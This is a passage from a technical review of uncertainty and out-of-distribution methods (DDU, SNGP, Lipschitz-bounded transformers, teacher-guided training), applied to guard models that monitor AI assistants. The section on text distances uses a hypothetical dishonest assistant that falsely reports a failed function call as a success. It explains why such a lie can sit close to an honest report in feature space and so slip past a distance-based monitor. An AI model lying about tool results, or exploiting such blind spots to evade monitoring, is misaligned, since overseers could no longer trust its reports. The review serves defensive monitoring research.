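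They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. One test used damaged photographs from German and other European cities. Another used a driving simulator. They trained the network on midday scenes, then gradually lowered the sun below the horizon or made the rain heavier. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
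|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU was the worst method in every column. In the simulator it did worse than guessing, so the pixels it scored as most familiar were slightly more likely to be mislabeled. In the paper's example images of the darkest scenes, all the networks labeled most of the sky as "building". If a dark sky's features resemble a building's, the density will be high even though the label is wrong, which could explain the result. SNGP did much better, although it did not beat plain entropy in every test, as the paper's text states. In the simulator the two were practically equal.

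One defense of DDU is that ranking errors is a different task from spotting novelty. A classifier may correctly label a slightly blurred cat, which is novel, and mislabel a familiar-looking animal halfway between a cat and a dog, which is not. DDU's inventors intended the density for novelty and the entropy for ambiguity, but Postels and colleagues used only the density. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) instead ranked DDU's predictions by entropy. DDU then did as well as an ordinary network at setting aside its own mistakes on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Those images were undamaged, so the result does not show how well entropy would work under a shift.

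The reply is fair, but error ranking still matters for a monitor, because a detector is most useful when it flags conversations that the guard model misclassifies. The harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD were novel, but the guard model already classified them correctly, so every flag the detector added was a false alarm.

If the reply is right, DDU should also do well in the same researchers' tests of novelty detection, but it did well in only some of them. After training on CIFAR-10, their version of DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.663, while an ensemble reached 0.937 and SNGP 0.925. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 for DDU. After training on CIFAR-100, it reached 0.809 on house numbers, better than the ensemble's 0.741, and it had the highest score of any method at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

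The poor CIFAR-10 result may come partly from the implementation. Postels and colleagues' DDU network was only 88.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for the original, and they also reduced the features to 100 numbers. The other methods they tested had similar limitations but still detected house numbers well, so DDU seems at least more fragile than SNGP.

### The strength of the regularizer

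If these methods work because they preserve distances, stronger regularization should improve their scores, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues varied the regularization strength on handwritten digits and measured how well the uncertainty ranked errors as they rotated the digits. The correlation between regularization strength and ranking quality was −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP.

The signs of the correlations are easy to misread because the parameter in both methods limits how far a layer can stretch its input, so a smaller value means stronger regularization. If the correlations were calculated with the parameter itself, as they seem to have been, stronger regularization went with slightly better rankings for DDU and worse ones for SNGP. If they were calculated with regularization strength, both directions reverse. In either case, the same regularizer had opposite effects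 in the two methods, which would be surprising if it were the main source of their performance. The researchers report a similarly weak link between regularization strength and novelty detection.

However, this experiment was not a good test of the theory. It used a small network with three ordinary hidden layers and, by the paper's description, no residual connections. Spectral normalization cannot prevent collapse without those connections. For these digits, the researchers also searched limits from 1 to 15, which are too loose to guarantee anything even in a residual network.

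MIR, which adds a second network that must reconstruct the input from the features, had a clear positive correlation of 0.76. The reconstruction task trains the first network to keep information about the input, whether or not it preserves distances. But a later paper, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023), found in simple examples that features irrelevant to the labels could collapse completely despite a reconstruction penalty. The penalty improved classification of colored versions of handwritten digits but not of more complex images, and it did not improve novelty detection.

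### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

Postels and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for the weak link. Spectral normalization preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images is the distance between their pixel values. They argue that this distance is not meaningful for data with thousands of dimensions.

For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. Painting a new object into a square of 8 by 8 pixels changes only 192 numbers. If each changes by 0.3, the image moves 0.3 × √192 ≈ 4.2. A lower bound of L₁ = 0.1 then guarantees that the network's features move by at least 0.55 when the image is brightened, but only by at least 0.42 when the object is added, even though the new object matters more.

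The bound is only a minimum, and training can push the new object's features much further apart. But training does this for differences that affect the labels, and the regularizer was supposed to preserve the differences that don't.

Preserving every difference between inputs can also reduce accuracy. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on plain handwritten digits and tested them on colored ones. Networks with a bi-Lipschitz constraint classified the colored digits less accurately. The researchers attribute this to the constraint keeping color in the network's features, where it interferes with recognizing the digit. The same sensitivity to color helps detect that the colored digits are new, so the developer has to trade accuracy on new inputs against the ability to detect them.

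This explanation is plausible, but Postels and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis and did not test another distance. Their results could equally be due to the missing residual connections, or to limits too loose to preserve any distance.

### Later and larger comparisons

Charpentier and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the constraints. They compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with residual connections plus a limit on stretching. They tested DUE and a density-based method called NatPN, but not DDU. In simple examples that they could plot, the constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections. Detection improved on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or microscope images of tissue.

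Pretraining made a bigger difference. When Charpentier and colleagues pretrained DUE's network on ImageNet instead of on CIFAR-100 alone, its average detection score over five collections of novel images rose from 81.7 to 90.2 out of 100. Some of the gain may come from an easier test, since ImageNet probably contains objects like those in the "novel" photographs. They also found that training the network and the uncertainty layer together usually worked better than fitting the layer to a fixed network. DDU fits its Gaussians to a fixed network, so its simplicity may hurt its performance.

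On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) ranked DDU last of 18 methods at detecting novel inputs, with an AUROC of 0.675. The "novel" inputs were damaged versions of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the test measured sensitivity to blur and noise rather than to new kinds of object. A Mahalanobis detector came first, but it was the only method trained on damage of the same severity. Its advantage disappeared when the damage was one level more severe.

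Two other groups tested DDU on new classes or entirely different images. Kotelevskii and colleagues (2022) compared it with ensembles of five networks, and Hofman and colleagues compared it with ensembles of ten. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the near images show types of objects absent from training, many of them easy to confuse with the familiar ones. The far images show textures, plants and animals. All figures are AUROC.

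| Test | Familiar images | Novel images | Ordinary network | Ensemble | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotelevskii and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.896 |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues | ImageNet | Artistic versions of ImageNet classes | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.801 |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.291 | 0.519 | 0.741 |
| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
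| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| Hofman and colleagues | ImageNet | Near | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.681 |
| Hofman and colleagues | ImageNet | Far | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.798 |

In the CIFAR rows, one DDU network does about as well as an ensemble or better, which confirms the original results and makes Postels and colleagues' figure of 0.663 look like an outlier. On ImageNet, DDU's large lead on ImageNet-O is partly due to how that collection was made, since its images were chosen to fool a classifier's confidence, which puts every confidence-based method at a disadvantage. DDU does almost 0.1 worse than an ordinary network on Hofman and colleagues' near images, which are mostly in-domain novelty.

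Hofman and colleagues also improved detection without further training. For each image, they took the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks in their CIFAR-10 ensemble gave to each class. Many sets of class probabilities fit within these ranges, and the novelty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among them. This score raised the AUROC on far images from 0.928 to 0.952, above DDU's.

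DDU did less well in their benchmark when used to choose which examples people should label next. A monitor's developer faces this choice whenever reviewers can check only some of the flagged conversations. Mukhoti and colleagues had found that DDU needed 160 labeled digits to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 245 for an ordinary network that picked examples by entropy. In Hofman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, picking images by density was no better than the standard method, which picks images whose top two classes are closest. On one of two datasets of numerical records, picking by density was much worse than picking at random.

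Outside these standard image sets, Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* that methods of this family generally improved both accuracy and calibration on two heart-scan tasks. Their version of DDU applied spectral normalization to the fully connected layers. The study concerned the reliability of ordinary predictions, so it has little bearing on detecting novel inputs.

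The weak ImageNet results may have more to do with the Gaussians than with the features. ImageNet has about 1,281 training images per class, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each class again has hundreds of directions with no measured variance. Kotelevskii and colleagues suspected that Gaussians fit ImageNet's features poorly, so they replaced the Gaussians with a density estimate based on nearby training images. The AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.824 on ImageNet-O and from 0.801 to 0.995 on the artistic versions. They saw a similar weakness in text. When ELECTRA, a 110-million-parameter language model, was trained on only a small part of the usual data, DDU sometimes detected unsupported requests to an assistant less well than the classifier's own confidence.

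A guard model would largely avoid the shortage of data, because it can fit a single Gaussian to tens of thousands of safe conversations, so DDU's failures on ImageNet are weak evidence against using it in a guard model. The evidence for using it is also thin. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the gains from spectral normalization on small photographs, and neither ImageNet benchmark ran DDU's detector on the same network without the regularizer. A developer who already uses Mahalanobis distance on a transformer has little reason yet to expect spectral normalization to catch many more new failures.

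## Transformers trained under Lipschitz bounds

Most of the experiments with DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU used convolutional image networks, but today's guard models are transformers. Transformers already have residual connections, so the missing part of the guarantee is a limit on how much each block can stretch distances, called a Lipschitz bound (L₂ in the bi-Lipschitz condition). Attention and layer normalization, two standard parts of a transformer, make this bound hard to obtain.

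### Why attention has no fixed limit

A dense layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so its limit depends only on those weights. Attention, which lets each token collect information from other tokens, computes its weights from the input. In a stripped-down version where each token is a single number, the output for token i is

yᵢ = Pᵢ₁x₁ + Pᵢ₂x₂ + …

where each weight Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ), and the weights for token i sum to 1. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that no finite bound holds for all inputs. Their proof looks at a token with the value 0, which gives every token equal weight, so its output is the average. A small change to that token shifts weight toward some of the others, and the output changes faster if the others are more spread out.

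Take three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, and move the first one slightly:

| s | First token moves from 0 to | Its output moves from 0 to | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 5,750 |

Attention's sensitivity grows with the size of the tokens, because it multiplies tokens by each other to get scores, then multiplies the resulting weights by the tokens again. Softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, does not cause this growth. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax at least halves the distance between any two inputs.

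Real transformers keep the inputs to attention within some range, so a finite Lipschitz bound exists. Kim and colleagues point out that this bound depends on the range and can be very large.

Layer normalization usually sets that range. It subtracts the average from a token's activations and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant. If the activations hardly vary, this division magnifies small differences by up to 1/√ε, which is about 316 for ε = 0.00001. Layer normalization can also cause collapse, because it removes differences in overall size. For example, it maps both (1, −1) and (2, −2) to almost exactly (1, −1). Inside a residual block the original input bypasses this step, but most language models also normalize once after the last block, with no bypass.

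Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which scores two tokens by the squared distance between them instead of their dot product. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz bound if the model uses the same weights for both tokens in the comparison. When changes are measured by Euclidean distance, the bound grows with the length of the text. By their formula, it is 23 times larger for 10,000 tokens than for 100, which is a drawback for a monitor that reads long conversations.

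The researchers also divided L2 attention by its Lipschitz bound, so that a residual block containing it would preserve distances. On a small task, predicting text one character at a time, this raised the loss of a two-layer model from 1.061 to 1.246. The gap nearly closed with more layers, and the best losses were 1.017 with ordinary attention and 1.029 with the constrained version. They constrained only the attention blocks, so the result does not show how much constraining a whole transformer would raise the loss.

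### Limiting every weight matrix

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained the whole network throughout training. They removed layer normalization and made two other changes to the architecture. They reduced the attention scores, so that attention cannot stretch distances as long as its inputs are small enough. They also replaced the usual residual sum, x + g(x), with a weighted average. For a network with M blocks, it is

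(1 − 1/M)·x + (1/M)·g(x)

Even if g does not increase distances, an ordinary residual block can double them, so 24 blocks can multiply them by almost 17 million. A stack of 24 blocks that use the weighted average instead cannot increase distances at all.

The weights also need a limit after every training step. A weight matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called its singular values. Spectral normalization scales all of them down together, so in the earlier example it cut 0.5 to 0.15, although only the other factor, 3, exceeded the limit of 0.9. Newhouse and colleagues developed an alternative, spectral capping, that ideally would leave the 0.5 unchanged. Their "soft cap" approximates this by applying two formulas to every singular value σ:

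σ → σ − aσ³, then σ → σ + aσ³

With a = 0.1, capping reduces a singular value of 1 by 2.7% but a value of 0.1 by only 0.0003%. A monitor's developer might prefer capping because it barely shrinks the weaker directions, which may contain features the labels don't need.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, matters as well. AdamW, the usual choice, puts no fixed limit on the spectral norm of an update. A newer optimizer called Muon limits it to the learning rate η. Suppose weight decay first multiplies a matrix of norm w by 1 − λη, and the update then adds at most η. The norm stops growing when

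w = w(1 − λη) + η

which gives w = 1/λ. With Muon, weight decay of 0.1 therefore keeps the norm at or below 10. Over 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon achieved lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

### The cost in accuracy

A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare, predicted the next character with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model without a bound, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the published model may be poorly tuned.

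Lipschitz bounds reduced performance much more in transformers with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text. The table also includes LipsFormer, an earlier design that replaces the parts of a transformer that have no Lipschitz bound but does not limit the weights during training.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
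| Ordinary transformer | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight limit 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight limit 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 nearly halved the transformer's accuracy. To match an ordinary transformer, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text.

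The bound is so large because the calculation assumes the worst case in every block and multiplies the results. Looser weight limits let activations grow from block to block, and the attention bound grows with the square of their size. But on a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the last model exceeded 160, so no activation could differ by more than 320 between two of those inputs. The network's actual sensitivity is probably far lower than 10²⁶⁴, and the bound gives almost no information about it.

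Later work has mostly used such limits to keep training stable. *Musec* (2026) builds a cap into the optimizer, which kept spectral norms below 10 in a run where they reached 300 to 400 with plain Muon. In image classification, *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled Lipschitz-bounded networks to billions of parameters, but left out attention because it is hard to bound. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues conclude that bounded transformers are currently better suited to stable training than to guarantees. They know of no transformer with guarantees against input changes as large as those that convolutional networks can withstand.

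### A limit on stretching is not a limit on shrinking

Like DUQ's one-sided penalty, a limit on stretching does not by itself prevent feature collapse, but the weighted average can help. If g stretches distances by at most 1, then by the residual-block argument each block keeps at least 1 − 2/M of the distance between two inputs, and 24 blocks together keep at least 0.12 of it. This bound is inferred from the design, not measured, and applies only to models like the one with a weight limit of 1. With a limit of 8, the two matrices in a dense block can stretch distances by a factor of 8 × 8 = 64, and the argument no longer gives a lower bound.

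Even a lower bound of 0.12 would not be enough for a guard model, because the bound covers the activations of all tokens together, while the guard model bases its decision on the last token alone. A difference could remain at the token where two conversations diverge and be almost absent at the last token.

Newhouse and colleagues also describe a method that raises small singular values to a minimum, but the models in the table have only upper limits. Even a minimum for every weight matrix would not guarantee that the model keeps different inputs distinct, because attention averages tokens. For example, two tokens with the values 1 and −1 average to 0, as do two with the values 2 and −2.

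The accuracy figures also may not predict how much accuracy a monitor would lose. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of options, while a guard model chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". A tight bound might reduce accuracy much less on the guard model's task, or it might make the model miss small differences that determine whether a reply is honest.

### Which distance should a text monitor preserve?

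The bi-Lipschitz condition requires a distance between inputs, which can be defined in several ways for text. The following example is based on the definition, not on experimental results.

Suppose a function call fails in a conversation of 300 tokens. An honest assistant reports the failure, while a dishonest one says that the call succeeded, and the two versions differ in only three tokens. Two honest conversations about unrelated subjects differ in all 300. If the distance is the number of tokens that differ, then

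- the features of the lie and the honest report are at most 3·L₂ apart, and
- the features of the two unrelated conversations are at least 300·L₁ apart.

With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the lie is within 6 units of the honest report, while the unrelated conversations are at least 150 units apart. If the training data contain the honest report, a nearest-neighbor detector will score the lie as very familiar. In general, whenever L₂ is less than 100 times L₁, the lie must be closer to the honest report than the unrelated conversations are to each other. So a network that preserves this distance well must keep the lie and the honest report close together.

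Mahalanobis distance could still detect the lie if honest conversations hardly vary in the direction that separates the lie from the honest report. The bi-Lipschitz condition allows this but does not ensure it.

The result also depends on the choice of distance. Language models represent each token as a vector, called its embedding. Suppose that every changed token moves its embedding by 1:

| Distance between texts | Lie and honest report | Unrelated conversations | Ratio |
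|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed tokens | 3 | 300 | 100 |
| Euclidean distance over all embeddings | 1.7 | 17.3 | 10 |
| Largest change in any one token | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Newhouse and colleagues use the last kind of distance. With it, the lie no longer has to be close to the honest report, but a harmless one-word change, such as "the call" to "that call", counts much the same as the change from "failed" to "succeeded".

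Another flaw of counting changed tokens position by position is that adding one word at the start shifts every later token, so nearly the whole text counts as different. Levenshtein distance avoids this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) derives Lipschitz bounds with respect to this distance for convolutional text classifiers. Extending them to transformers is difficult because of attention and the way tokenizers group characters into tokens. Such a bound is useful against typing errors, but it also limits how much a classifier's output can change when "safe" becomes "unsafe", an edit of only two letters.

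Like pixel distance in images, none of these measures reflects differences in meaning. To catch the lie, a monitor should use a distance that is small between paraphrases and large when a reply contradicts the result of the call. Liu and colleagues suggest data augmentation and pretraining for handling the word "not". Both apply here too, but augmentation again covers only the differences that a developer anticipates.

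### Different prompts get different features, but not useful distances

One result seems to rule out feature collapse in language models altogether. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard language model almost surely gives every prompt different features at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random starting weights. The argument has four steps:

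1. For any two prompts, the distance between their features depends smoothly on the model's weights. More precisely, its square is a real-analytic function of them.
2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. It is not zero for all weights, because one can choose weights that make the last token copy information from the first place where the prompts differ.
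4. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and gradient descent almost surely does not move them into one. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

This excludes identical features but allows nearly identical ones. Suppose a model has a single weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and two prompts have the same features only if the weight is exactly 0.5. The weight has zero probability of being exactly 0.5 but a 0.2% chance of being within 0.001 of it. Similarly, weight decay in the linear classifier keeps shrinking the unneeded weight without making it exactly zero.

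Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Whether a detector could use such a gap depends on how widely familiar prompts vary in the same direction.

They also recovered complete prompts from a small model's activations. Their method runs the model on one candidate token after another and checks whether the activations match the recorded ones, so it can use differences much too small for a distance-based detector. For a guard model, the result suggests that the information separating a lie from an honest report is probably still present in some form, but Mahalanobis distance or a simple probe may not be able to find it.

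von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, came closer to measuring usable distances. For pairs of texts of equal length, he divided the distance between their last-token features by the number of tokens that differed, and recorded the value below which the lowest 1% of pairs fell. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, this estimate of L₁ tended to fall as texts grew longer.

Some of that fall may come only from dividing by more tokens. The pairs were random, so most of their tokens probably differed. If the features of unrelated texts are the same distance apart at every text length, dividing by 512 tokens instead of 16 makes the estimate 32 times smaller. The experiment also did not test pairs that differ by only a few tokens, the pairs that matter for the false report.

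Rounding can make slightly different activations identical. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts ended up with identical activations. At 8 bits, none did. A developer who compresses stored features to save memory would need to check for such collisions.

### No test on a guard model

A broad literature search in December 2026 found no guard model trained with these regularizers and tested on misbehavior withheld from training, though such work may exist. A direct test would be to train the MOOD guard model with and without Lipschitz bounds, add the same Mahalanobis detector to both versions, and compare their recall on the function-calling lies.

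Lipschitz bounds would be hard to add to an existing model. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing vision transformers to have a smaller Lipschitz bound makes them difficult to train and leaves their accuracy very low. With LoRA, a developer could limit only the added weights. That would restrict how much fine-tuning can change the features, but the whole network would still have no useful bound.

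## Keeping the lost features with a teacher network or an earlier layer

A Lipschitz bound depends on some distance between inputs, and no simple distance between texts reflects their meaning. The three methods below avoid that problem by taking the missing features from a network pretrained on broad data or from an earlier layer of the trained network. Researchers have tested these methods only on images.

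### A frozen network in front of the classifier

Frozen and trained features do badly on opposite kinds of novelty. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbor detector on frozen DINOv2 features for ten single-domain datasets. Its average FPR@95 was 0.9% on novel images from outside the dataset's domain and 79.7% on novel images from within it. The same detector did worse out-of-domain and better in-domain when it used features from a ResNet-50 trained for each dataset.

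DINOv2 learned without labels, which may explain why it is weak at detecting in-domain novelty. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), which introduced the test with randomly withheld classes, argues that features learned independently of the labels may lack the information needed to separate familiar classes from withheld ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore use both networks, one after the other:

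1. They pass every training image through frozen DINOv2 and store its features.
2. They compute each training image's distance to its 50th-nearest neighbor among the stored features, and set a threshold that 99% of the training images fall below.
3. For a new image, they compute the same distance. If it is above the threshold, they flag the image as out-of-domain and stop.
4. Otherwise, they apply an ordinary OOD detector to the trained classifier's features.

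For colon tissue, the threshold was about 0.47. A photograph of a house number with a distance score of 1.2 would fail the first stage. A picture of an unfamiliar tissue type with a score of 0.4 would pass, so the second stage would have to detect it.

Adding the two detectors' scores together would be simpler, but each detector would then weaken the result on inputs the other handles well. The trained classifier's unreliable score for a handwritten digit would obscure DINOv2's clear one, and DINOv2's score for an unfamiliar tissue type would obscure the classifier's. The weighted sum in MOOD has the same weakness.

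The table shows the average FPR@95 with a trained ResNet-50. ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing the classifier's outputs.

| Second-stage detector | In-domain: alone | In-domain: with filter | Out-of-domain: alone | Out-of-domain: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 64.4% | 64.3% | 25.8% | 2.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 60.0% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 72.3% | 47.7% | 4.1% |

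The filter nearly solves out-of-domain detection for two of the three detectors and barely changes in-domain detection. In-domain detection did get worse when the second-stage classifier was a fine-tuned DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbor detector, with the figure rising from 61.9% to 65.2%.

The small gain for Mahalanobis distance is odd because the first stage is the same whichever detector follows it. On colon tissue, frozen DINOv2 features alone had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 0.0%. The complete filter had 0.2% with nearest neighbors and 6.9% with Mahalanobis distance. The four steps above can't produce that difference, so it probably comes from how the code merges the two stages into one ranking. A developer using Mahalanobis distance in the second stage should check how the code does this before relying on the published figure.

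The averages also leave out the rock dataset, where the filter did poorly. Its out-of-domain FPR@95 there was still 52.5% with nearest neighbors in the second stage. The rock photographs vary a lot, and outliers such as a "marble" image that shows a kitchen countertop pushed the threshold up to about 1.78. If the features have length 1, as in Sun and colleagues' detector, two images can be at most 2 apart, so almost no image could fail the first stage. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile instead of the 99th cut the FPR@95 to 27.9%, but it also doubles the share of familiar images that the filter rejects.

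DINOv2 may have seen images like the "novel" ones during its own training. To address this possibility, Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, since they consider both X-rays and colon tissue new to DINOv2. The model's frozen features separated the two with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

### Training the classifier to predict what its labels leave out

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues argued that one set of features can't serve both kinds of detection when the training data come from a single domain. But in March 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to build a set that could. Their method, Teacher-Guided Training, uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher while the classifier, the student, learns.

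Let u(x) be the teacher's features for an image, μ their average over the training set, and μ_c their average over class c. The differences μ_c − μ are the directions in which the teacher's features separate the classes. With these differences as the columns of a matrix U, the training target is

P = U(UᵀU + εI)⁻¹Uᵀ

u_dom(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ)

P picks out the part of a vector that lies along the class directions, and I − P removes that part. The small constant ε keeps the matrix inversion stable.

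The student computes its own features z and uses them to classify the image as usual. A small extra network h also tries to predict u_dom(x) from z. The loss is

L = L_CE + λ·average of [1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x))]

L_CE is the cross-entropy classification loss, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The second term is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1. After training, they discard the teacher and h, and fit an ordinary OOD detector to z.

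Suppose the teacher has three features, μ is (0, 0, 0), and the two class averages are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). An image of the first class has the features (0.9, 0.3, 0.4). Removing the class direction leaves (0, 0.3, 0.4).

A collapsed student's features contain only the class. If the target were the teacher's full features, this student could predict (1, 0, 0) and get a cosine of 0.87, for a loss of 0.13. With the class direction removed from the target, the same prediction has a cosine of 0 and a loss of 1. No other fixed prediction would do much better, because the targets within each class average out to about zero. To reduce the loss, the student has to keep information that its labels don't require.

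However, subtracting μ also removes whatever all the training images share. For a classifier of satellite photographs, the target contains differences in haze, season and texture, but not the features that make an image a satellite photograph, so the student never directly learns what separates its domain from others. Any improvement on handwritten digits is a side effect of keeping richer features.

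The side effect was substantial for a ResNet-50 student. The table gives average FPR@95 over eight datasets. The figures come from the paper's tables because its text gives different numbers in places.

| Student | Detector | Out-of-domain: ordinary | Out-of-domain: with teacher | In-domain: ordinary | In-domain: with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
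| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbors | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| ResNet-50 | Confidence in the top class | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |
| DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 22.30% | 21.46% | 68.30% | 64.17% |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbors | 31.87% | 29.99% | 66.94% | 65.99% |

Unlike the two-stage filter, the teacher also improved in-domain detection, by 11 points for Mahalanobis distance. But the teacher's frozen features are poor at in-domain detection on their own. On colon tissue, Mahalanobis distance on those features had an in-domain FPR@95 of 100%. Some of that failure is due to the detector, since nearest neighbors on frozen DINOv2 features had an FPR@95 of 67.4% on colon tissue in the 2025 tests.

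The size of the out-of-domain gain is uncertain. The 11.6-point improvement is measured from an average of 25.55% for the ordinary ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance, but the paper's separate results for each dataset average 22.5%. Measured from 22.5%, the improvement would be about 8.5 points.

The teacher helped much less when the student was also a DINOv2 model. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student with the same design and starting weights already has most of what the teacher could add. If so, part of the ResNet-50's gain may come from learning from a stronger, different model, and would remain even if the class directions were kept. Training a student on the teacher's full features would test this, but they don't report that comparison.

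The effects on accuracy fit the same explanation. The teacher raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks, from 52.9% to 57.8% on food and from 90.0% to 92.4% on waste. Accuracy hardly changed on four other datasets, and it fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses. Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra task conflicted with telling similar poses apart.

In a test on satellite images, Mahalanobis distance was not very sensitive to λ. Its out-of-domain FPR@95 was between 1.8% and 4.8% for four values of λ from 0.5 to 2, compared with 13.7% for ordinary training. The energy score was less stable: its FPR@95 was 10.3% at λ = 1 and 23.1% at λ = 1.5.

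### Contrastive training as a failed remedy

Supervised contrastive learning also changes the training loss, but it made out-of-domain detection worse in the 2026 tests. FPR@95 rose from 25.55% to 32.02% for Mahalanobis distance and from 34.98% to 44.39% for nearest neighbors. For in-domain detection, it rose from 70.12% to 80.76% for Mahalanobis distance but fell from 70.28% to 64.68% for nearest neighbors.

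The theory of collapse would predict this. Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together, which rewards a network for dropping the differences between them, while Teacher-Guided Training rewards it for keeping those differences.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues cited poor contrastive results as evidence that extra loss terms alone can't prevent collapse. Teacher-Guided Training is itself an extra loss term, so whether such a term prevents collapse depends on what information it trains the network to keep.

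### Using an earlier layer of the same network

Both of these methods need a second network. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, instead look for an earlier layer that still has the missing features. Their method needs no change to the trained network, and works as follows:

1. At each layer, compute the share of the features' variance that lies within classes. A share near zero means that each class has shrunk to a point.
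2. At each layer, also classify validation images by the nearest class center, and record the accuracy.
3. Among the layers with a within-class share above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If its share is close to 0.2, combine it with the next layer.
4. Compress the chosen layer's activations to a shorter vector.
5. Fit one Gaussian per class to these vectors, as in DDU, and use the density to detect novel inputs. For predictions, train a new linear classifier on the same vectors.

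The two scores trade off against each other because early layers keep plenty of variation but don't yet separate the classes, while late layers may classify well after losing that variation. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the chosen layer had a within-class share of 0.28 and an accuracy of 95%.

The fourth step is necessary because a layer can have too many activations for a full covariance matrix to be practical. For that layer, the matrix would be 131,072 by 131,072, or about 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss compute a separate covariance matrix for each channel and use a tensor version of PCA to find a few directions to keep. After compression, the within-class share was 0.50 and the accuracy 94%.

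They compared this method with spectral normalization, starting with where collapse occurs. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the within-class share fell below 0.2 well before the final layer, while with spectral normalization it fell that low only at the final layer. They think some earlier layers of the ordinary network behave like the last feature layer of the normalized one, so a developer can get the same benefit by using features from one of those earlier layers.

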